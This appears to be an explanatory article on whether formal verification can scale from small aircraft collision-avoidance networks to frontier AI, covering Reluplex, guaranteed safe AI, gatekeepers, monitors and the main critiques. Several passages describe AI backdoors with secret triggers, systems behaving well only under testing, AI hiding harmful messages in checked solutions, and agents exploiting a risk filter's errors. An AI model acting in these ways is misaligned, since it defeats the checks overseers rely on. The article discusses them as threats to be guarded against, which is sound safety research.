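# Can formal verification scale from small learned controllers to frontier AI systems?

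## What a formal guarantee is and what it can be about

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers and the writers of some safety-critical software have relied on it for decades. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their behaviour as a program that a person could read. Instead, training adjusts thousands or billions of numerical weights, called parameters, which together determine the behaviour. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe verification as successful for traditionally designed systems and as an open problem for neural networks.

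Proofs about small neural networks exist, but researchers disagree about whether comparable proofs are possible for the most capable AI systems. Much of that disagreement is about what a proof covers and what it leaves out. A set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions illustrates most of these issues.

### Testing and proving

Large commercial aircraft carry equipment that warns of possible collisions. A newer system, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a table listing the best manoeuvre for each situation, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verification program on these prototype networks,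 which have been a standard example in the field since.

Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, the direction it is flying, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, either weakly at 1.5 degrees a second or strongly at 3. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

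Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested situations between the tested ones, and a network may give a wrong advisory in any of them. The conclusions we can draw from a test also depend on where its cases came from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. We can infer a low failure rate, but only for similar conditions. If other motorists later start to drive more aggressively around such cars, the inference may no longer hold.

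A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification in every case its model covers. A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, as a toy network from Katz and colleagues illustrates. The network has one input, x, and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. Suppose the output must never exceed 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Testing could never cover every value of x, but a proof needs only two cases. If x is zero or more, max(0, −x) is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, max(0, x) is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

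Units of this type, called ReLUs, are very common in neural networks. Each one either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can check. One collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, so in the worst case a verifier would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, needed to check far fewer because it often had to split only about a tenth of the units into the two cases.

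### What a verifier does

A specification is a precise statement of required or forbidden behaviour. For a single network f, it can consist of a set X of inputs and a set U of forbidden outputs. The network meets the specification if

f(x) ∉ U for every x in X.

In one specification from the Reluplex study, X contains situations where the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and U contains the outputs that give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. This means the aircraft must never continue as if there were no conflict when another is flying straight at it.

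A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification, or to find a case where it fails. Reluplex does both by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies in U. If it shows that none exists, the specification holds for all of X. Reluplex found no counterexample to the head-on rule in any of the 42 networks the rule covered, after a total of just under eight hours of computing. It did find one for a different rule, which requires a network that has just advised a weak left turn, when there is plenty of vertical separation, to either continue that advice or clear the conflict. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network.

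A network can violate a specification because the specification is wrong. In 35 of the networks, Reluplex found violations of a rule that "clear of conflict" should never rank as the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the rule needed changing. A verifier could not have discovered this, because it has nothing to check the specification against.

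A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. In the toy network, when x lies between −1 and 1, each hidden unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. Passing limits through a network layer by layer like this is called bound propagation, and here it takes very little computation. The limits are correct but too loose to show that the output stays below 1. A verifier that stopped there would be sound but incomplete, because it would have to return "unknown". If it splits the problem at x = 0 and computes limits for each half separately, they become tight enough to prove the property. This method is called branch and bound.

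Even a complete verifier may need more time than is available in practice. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponentially long running times in the worst case. Reluplex is complete in theory, but it ran out of time on one of the ten specifications altogether and on four of the 45 networks for another.

A provably sound algorithm can lose its guarantee when it is implemented. The algorithm behind Reluplex is provably sound, but the program uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be much slower. Katz and colleagues added checks on the rounding error, but acknowledged that these do not restore the guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues report that the annual competition awarded 10 points for a correct result in 2025 and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Counterexamples are easier to trust than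 proofs because anyone can run the network on the input and check the result.

### One decision and a whole flight

Many of the controllers that researchers hope to verify are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists its parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P that gives the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The aim of training is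 a policy with a high expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), the discounted sum of rewards over time.

The collision-avoidance networks fit this setting, except that they did not learn their policy by trial and error. Engineers modeled aircraft encounters as a Markov decision process, computed the table directly from that model, and then trained the networks to copy the table. How the networks were trained makes no difference to a verifier, which receives only the finished network.

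Whether the specification concerns one decision or a whole run does make a difference. The head-on rule concerns one decision. It takes a situation as given and constrains the advisory that follows. But the system is meant to prevent collisions, and a collision results from many advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. A controller and its environment acting on each other over time form a closed loop. The specification for a closed loop is about states. From every allowed starting state s₀, the state sₜ at every later time t must not be unsafe. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors add up.

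A proof about a closed loop therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, which the head-on rule did not need. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that there was still no proof that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022) tried to provide one in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They deliberately chose a world model that made the controller's task easier. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys each advisory at once. The specification was that two aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

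Bak and Tran worked backwards from all the possible collisions. They divided the collisions into small groups and computed, one second at a time, which earlier states could have led to each group given the advisories that the networks issue. To make this manageable, they rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before running the networks. If a chain of earlier states reaches an allowed starting position, the specification fails.

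It failed within about a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the collisions with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back in. Reluplex had proved the head-on rule for these same prototype networks five years earlier. Both results are correct, because satisfying that rule does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

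Bak and Tran also measured how well testing would have done under the same assumptions. In level flight, a batch of 1.5 million random simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average fell to 0.07, so a tester would need about 21 million encounters to expect one collision. The simulated collisions also covered a narrower range of conditions. In the changing-altitude case, none involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

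The method did yield a proof for part of the original problem. With the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran showed in about 32 minutes that no collision can occur. But this guarantee covers the controller with rounded inputs and assumes that intruders never turn. The unrounded networks, or an intruder that manoeuvres, would require another proof.

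### Four things a proof can be about

The proofs in the aircraft example have so far been about a network's input-output behaviour or about a controller together with its environment. Two other things a proof can be about are at least as important for more advanced AI.

A formal guarantee can be about an AI system's output. Suppose that a large AI system, far too complex to verify, proposes flight plans. A small checking program might still prove that a particular plan stays at least 500 feet from every other filed route. A gatekeeper, meaning a component that lets a proposed action through only with such a proof, could then block any plan without one. Similarly, if an AI writes a sorting program along with a proof that the program correctly sorts every possible list, users need to trust the proof checker but not the AI. The guarantee covers only that program. The next program needs its own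 proof, and neither proof shows how the AI behaves on other tasks.

One can also prove properties of the software and hardware around the AI. On an aircraft, ordinary code would have to read the sensors, pick one of the 45 networks and pass on its advisory. A proof that this code always picks the right network would be useful, but it would not show whether the network's advice is good. In a large AI system, the counterpart might be the software that controls which files and machines the AI can access.

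A guarantee can cover several of these objects together. In the research agenda that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, guarantees cover an AI agent along with the system's other physical, hardware and software components, and are assessed using a world model, a specification and a verifier. But progress on one object does not necessarily carry over to another. The head-on proofs did not rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found. A faster way to prove AI-written code correct would not speed up a search through 300 ReLUs, and a flawless operating system will still run a bad policy. "Verified AI" can refer to any of these objects, so the phrase is unclear unless the object is named.

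### How far apart the sizes are

Each collision-avoidance network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs. Counting one weight per connection and one constant per unit gives 300 parameters for the first hidden layer, 12,750 for the other five, and 255 for the output layer. That is 13,305 parameters per network, or roughly 600,000 for all 45 networks.

For comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a large language model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 210 million times as many as one collision-avoidance network has. Such a model uses only some of its parameters at any one moment. Its predecessor Kimi K3, which has the same total, activates 104 billion at a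 time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That is still nearly eight million times as many as the collision-avoidance network has.

These ratios roughly indicate the distance, but parameter count is only one measure of difficulty, and sometimes a poor one. When Katz and colleagues verified networks of identical size, one rule took about five minutes per network on average, and another took 50 hours on a single network. The size of the input set can matter just as much. For one network and one starting point, they proved in six seconds that small disturbances of the inputs would not change the advisory. When they allowed disturbances ten times as large, the proof took four hours.

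Bak and Tran's approach hardly depends on the number of parameters, because it only runs the network and never analyses its insides. It does need the number of distinct inputs to be small, which is possible when the input is five rounded numbers but not when it is text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and Kimi K3 accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

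Writing the specification can also be hard, whatever the size of the model. The head-on rule is easy to write down because "directly ahead" and "turn" correspond to numbers that the network already handles. The rule that an AI should never take an action that might plausibly cause a person harm would first need formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues mention theoretical proposals for both but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general.

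## The case for requiring proofs of safety from powerful AI

Despite these difficulties, several prominent AI researchers argue that developers should have to prove the most powerful systems safe. Dalrymple and colleagues make the fullest case. Their group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicist Max Tegmark. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass exceptionally strict safety certification, and they think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that test results alone should not be enough.

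### What the guarantee means

In their agenda, guaranteed safe AI, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties have no known probabilities. Engineers may know how often a component fails, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of what a particular person will do, so the model lists the possibilities and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. In Bak and Tran's collision study, the intruder always flew straight. A more cautious model would let it make any turn an aircraft can physically make.

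The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. In the simplest case the number is a probability of harm, and the guarantee has the form

P(harm) ≤ p for every distribution P that the world model allows under the policy.

Here p is the acceptable level of risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set through collective deliberation. A proof that harm cannot happen corresponds to p = 0.

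A proof of safety depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. This is one reason to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again.

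Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
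| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
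| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

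An abstraction is a simpler model that covers everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues think only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. But a high level in one column cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof that uses a level 1 world model would be sound, but it would be about a simulator that nobody understands.

### Why testing would not be enough

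Dalrymple and colleagues expect the gaps that testing leaves to matter even more as AI systems become more capable. They note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author, set up a programme on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), adds that users also build software that calls a model repeatedly in complex ways, which creates far more situations than any tester could cover.

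Some failures might also be deliberate. Someone with access to the training process could plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and cryptography can make the trigger very hard to find. A capable enough system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. More tests of the same kind would not help in either case, because the system fails only under conditions that those tests don't include.

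Bak and Tran's study supports part of this argument, since their backward search found collisions that millions of random tests could easily have missed. But that search was feasible because the controller had only five inputs. The weaknesses of testing are a good reason to want proofs about more capable systems, but they do not make those proofs easier to obtain.

Other dangerous industries already work to numerical limits. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, writes that nuclear standards often require systems to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. ARIA (2024) quoted him as wanting AI with the kind of assurance people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Testing alone could hardly establish such a low failure rate. If each year of operation is an independent trial, a tester would need about 30,000 years without a failure to be 95%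 confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. These comparisons support setting numerical limits and understanding the system theoretically. They don't support formal proof in particular, since safety engineers also estimate risks by combining the measured failure rates of parts. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a safety case can rest on empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. The case for proof in particular depends on the possibility of deliberate failure, because a measured failure rate is of little use if the system behaves differently once the measuring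 stops.

### Why an untrusted AI could find the proofs

Proofs about complicated systems take specialists a great deal of work. Supporters expect AI, even untrusted AI, to do most of it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably safe systems* that a valid proof can be extremely hard to find because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length. But a program of only 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. Even an AI far more intelligent than any human could not get a false theorem past a correct checker.

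The search also becomes much easier if an AI can break a proof into parts. With two possible symbols at each position, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. If the proof splits into two halves of length 20 that can be searched separately, there are only about two million strings to search. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find such splits because good programmers already reason this way, with an argument for each part of a program and another for how the parts combine. They cited a 2022 system from Meta that proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems as evidence of progress.

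However, a checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 restatement of the ARIA programme's aims, its current director, Nora Ammann, writes that AI can do the hard work of searching for proofs while the checker stays small and trusted. She says trust then rests mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit carefully, and that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. So it may be safe to let an untrusted AI search for proofs, but not to let it decide what to prove without supervision.

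### Designing systems to be verifiable

Checking a proof is only useful if there is one to find, and verifiers already struggle with networks of a few hundred units. Supporters reply that engineers can design a system so that a proof is possible, instead of accepting whatever training produces, much as bridge builders choose structures whose strength they can calculate.

Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to adapt a large model into a network that is easier to verify, for example by removing connections or by training a smaller network to copy it. Any case the verifier found that broke the specification would go back into the training data. Engineers can also divide a system into components, prove properties of each and combine the results. Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. For example, one can formally define a safe distance between a car and the objects around it, but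 nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian.

People might also understand a world model well enough to audit it even if they could never understand the AI that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

Whether verifiable systems can match the performance of ordinary ones is an empirical question. Dalrymple planned to test this with a simulated controller that would have proven safety bounds and still outperform uncertified alternatives. ARIA has since cancelled that part of the programme, and its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of frontier AI progress.

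### Allowing only proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed a stronger version in 2023. They would let powerful computers run only proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Provably compliant hardware would enforce the rule by checking each program's proof before running it and rejecting any program without a valid one. Similar hardware would control drones, laboratories and weapons.

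They illustrate this with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The AI would output a design only with a proof that the design was safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine would require its own proof of safety before operating, and so would the drones meant to spread the virus. An attacker would therefore have to defeat several independent barriers, even with a stolen or openly published AI model.

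Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under this scheme will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would still discover useful algorithms, which an AI would then turn into ordinary code, either by writing it directly or by analysing the trained network. They expect no loss of performance because, they argue, the strength of neural networks lies in how well they learn rather than how they run. But they give no example of a large language model converted this way. They also concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can write out its own knowledge as code, which some researchers think would be too late.

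Their subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AI. They argue that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. One could indeed prove any true safety property of a finite system in principle, by checking every state. But the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. The argument therefore supports a weaker but still serious claim, that without a proof, people cannot be sure that a more intelligent adversary has not found a flaw.

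Dalrymple and colleagues let developers keep using neural networks. Their framework applies regardless of how the AI was built, and the verifier can check either the AI or just its output. If every output passes, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network that produced it. Tegmark and Omohundro also accept proofs about individual actions from AI that nobody understands, but they require the general-purpose AI they would deploy to consist entirely of verified code. This difference matters greatly for feasibility, because a verifier that checks only outputs never has to analyse a network with trillions of parameters.

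### A gatekeeper for a power grid

ARIA's programme took a middle course, in which the frontier model stays unverified but helps build a smaller system that has a guarantee. Dalrymple's favourite example is the power grid. Human operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep spare fossil-fuel plants running even when renewable energy is plentiful. An AI could balance supply and demand more efficiently, but a single bad decision might cut off power to a whole region.

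Engineers and a frontier AI would first build the world model, which would describe how power flows through the grid, how fast batteries charge and drain, and how far demand and weather might vary. Human experts would audit the model and turn safety requirements into formal specifications. Dalrymple's examples are never letting the voltage fall below a set level and always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power.

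A second AI would train the controller, a neural network designed to be verifiable. A third would search for a proof that the controller's probability of breaking the specification stays below the agreed limit under all the conditions in the world model. A separate, formally verified proof-checker would check the proof. The operators would deploy the controller only if the proof passed.

Verifying every possible situation in advance may take too much computing, so the gatekeeper can instead check each action just before it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid's batteries hold 100 megawatt-hours and the specification requires them to keep at least 60, enough to supply 120 megawatts of essential demand for 30 minutes. The controller proposes to draw 70 megawatts for the next half hour. This would leave 65 megawatt-hours if all went to plan, but according to the world model,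 the actual draw can be up to 20% higher. In the worst case only 58 megawatt-hours would remain, so the gatekeeper blocks the action. It would allow a draw of 60 megawatts, which would leave at least 64 megawatt-hours.

Operators can't switch off a grid when verification fails, so the design includes a backup policy. This policy might keep more power plants running than necessary, which costs more but is safe in a wider range of situations. A monitor also compares incoming measurements with the world model. If demand rises above anything the model allows for, the proof no longer applies and the backup takes over.

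Ammann still describes much the same arrangement in 2026, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and the guarantee applies to their combined behaviour. A working version for a real grid is some way off. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project in which learned agents coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. The researchers say that the lack of safety guarantees prevents companies from adopting such agents, and they aim to extend their software to ARIA's gatekeeper. So far they list two results, a method for coordinating many devices and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency, and neither is a gatekeeper.

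### Estimating the risk when nobody knows the right model

The grid example assumes that experts can agree on a world model, but several models may fit the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers this problem by imagining a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the other members may outweigh the one who correctly foresees harm. It can avoid this by always following the member who predicts the most harm, but then a single far-fetched theory could block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that remain plausible given the data.

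Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the risk of harm from an action is 0.1%, 30% and 90% under each, respectively. The average risk is about 4.3%, so a filter with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it drops only the 2% theory. The highest risk under the remaining theories is 30%, so the filter rejects the action.

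Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept,

at every time and for every action. The method resembles the shields that researchers compute for small systems, except that nobody has to know the true model. Developers do not have to write down a definition of harm either, although they do need data that carry information about it.

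Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The payouts depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and the agent starts out treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Over 10,000 rounds of up to 25 pulls each, a filter with α near 1 allowed frequent explosions. With α near 0, the filter prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little.

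This is a serious problem for the guarantee. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives no assurance unless α is below about 0.001, and very small values of α made the filter block nearly everything. The true theory of a real environment would start with a probability far smaller than 1 in 1,024, if the system's list of theories included it at all. At larger values of α, the inequality held much more often in the experiment than the theorem requires, but the filter usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions it needs to catch.

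Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be overcautious and suggest that an agent could learn from a mentor which actions are harmless. They also expect to need neural networks to estimate the probabilities, because exact calculation would take too long. Those estimates would contain errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the errors.

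## The case that proofs will not reach frontier AI

The best-known critics of this agenda like formal verification but think the agenda's supporters promise too much. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) identifies Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library with about a million users and turned down an offer to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

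Hatfield-Dodds divides the proposals into three types and has a separate objection to each. The first is to verify a network's weights, the second is to verify an AI against a world model and a safety specification, and the third is to have AI write verified software that would replace general-purpose AI.

### Verifying the weights

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that a proof that ignores rounding may not apply to the network that actually runs. Rounding is also the reason Reluplex lost its strict guarantee.

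Steve Omohundro answered the point about rounding in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), saying that a verifier can track an interval that is certain to contain the true value, whatever the rounding. But like the limits in bound propagation, these intervals can become very wide. Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the interval from −1 to 1. Another commenter argued that in a model with 405 billion parameters the intervals would become too wide to prove anything. A verifier can narrow them by tracking how the quantities are related, but tracking every relation would take exponentially long.

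The two camps mostly agree about the weights themselves. Ammann accepts that large models are intractable to reason about directly, and Omohundro does not expect anyone to verify transformers, the type of network behind language models, in this way. Both want to check what the AI proposes to do instead. The first objection is therefore a good reason not to expect proofs about a frontier model's weights, but it does not apply to gatekeepers.

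### Proofs about the physical world

The first limitation Dickson describes is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail. It did not guarantee a successful landing, or even that the computer would keep running if a transistor was defective. Dickson expects any guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover only a rough approximation of its behaviour, over short periods.

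Hatfield-Dodds objects to world models for a similar reason. He thinks they only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model must be correct, not exact. A model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. If the model allows for everything the real system can do, a proof about the model also holds for the system. Dickson also lists as a limitation that engineers would need complete data about the initial state of the world. Ammann gives the same answer here, that they only need the true initial state to be among those the model allows.

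It is hard to make the model broad enough to be correct but narrow enough to be useful. A model in which anything can happen is correct, but no action would pass verification. Ammann's example of a good simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and adding three simulated springs made the model accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she notes that this simplification had no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that simple models can work well, but it is much harder to show that a model has left nothing out. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on her post, calls it "risible" to claim that correct and informative models of this kind are feasible.

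He also thinks that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model fits, and the monitor checks whether it still does. His complaint does show how easily the word "guarantee" can mislead people who don't know about that condition.

Short-lived guarantees may be less of a problem than Dickson suggests. Ammann describes a version of the main-controller-and-backup design called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system back to safety after the main controller's next few steps, not that the main controller will stay safe indefinitely. The design works only where there is a safe state to return to. A power grid may have one, but there is none once people have read a persuasive message.

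### The most serious threats

Dickson also argues that the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model. He does not expect anyone to prove that a DNA-synthesis machine is safe or that a chatbot will never misinform, and he has even lower expectations for proofs against loss of control over AI.

Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the approach suits well-understood domains that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. But she argues that many narrow applications could add up, because verified software and hardware in critical infrastructure would leave a rogue AI, or a criminal using AI, with fewer ways to cause a disaster.

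This answer frustrates Hatfield-Dodds, who complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether verification is feasible, and about the dangers of powerful AI when asked why it matters. He would welcome better software security but does not regard it as an AI safety agenda. Other commenters disagreed, since a developer's safety measures achieve little if someone steals the model. His complaint is still fair, because a proof about a grid controller provides no assurance about a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

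Guarding against manipulation might require much more than proving a solution correct, because an AI could hide a harmful message or effect inside a solution that passes every check. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has solutions that anyone could prove unique, and how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested limiting how many such answers people receive, but admitted that nobody knows a safe limit.

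Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time. He accepts that it will help prove theorems, but he thinks writing the models and specifications is harder. If that takes a superintelligence, the help will come too late. Ammann expects much weaker AI to help by suggesting parts of a model and looking for cases that would surprise the people writing it, who would still audit the result.

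The last limitation Dickson raises is that someone who receives a proof about a device cannot easily tell whether the device in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. He concludes that such proofs would require intensive and continuous inspections. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but she agrees that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

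### Building only what can be verified

Omohundro's main reply, which he also posted under Ammann's post, is that engineers choose what to build, so they do not have to verify the world as they find it. Chip designers, for example, follow layout rules that give them strong guarantees that a chip will behave as intended, even though the underlying physics is complicated.

This is a good answer to the claim that real systems are too complicated for proof. But a designer who accepts only verifiable systems may have to give up a lot of what makes AI useful, which leads to Hatfield-Dodds's third objection.

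He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, because explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A developer who deployed only proven software would lose those tasks to competitors. He also considers it unstable to build AI only as a tool that answers questions. Someone can turn the tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it express the action as commands for a robot, and running the whole process in a loop.

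Omohundro replies that his approach still uses machine learning. A neural network can do any computation, provided that it supplies a proof with each solution. He wants gatekeepers in the infrastructure that AI agents would use, because tools turn into agents so easily. He says that an AI that can't prove its actions are safe should not take them in a dangerous setting. A commenter on the list of projects thought that this rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous use.

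Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, is more optimistic. He conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a neural network's knowledge as verified code when the network is more intelligent. He reports that AI can already write code with a proof of correctness in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and in 27% in Lean. But these figures measure how well AI writes programs to a given specification, not how much of a language model's ability could be turned into a program.

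Competition is a strong reason to doubt that companies will adopt proofs voluntarily. It is a weaker argument against a legal requirement, because a rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of skipping the proof. But the rule would have to cover every developer whose models could cause harm, and Omohundro himself worries that models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of it.

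### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically. Hatfield-Dodds thought this was a neat test of the whole approach and offered to bet against it. Someone who co-wrote Dalrymple's paper, apparently Ben Goldhaber, accepted and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

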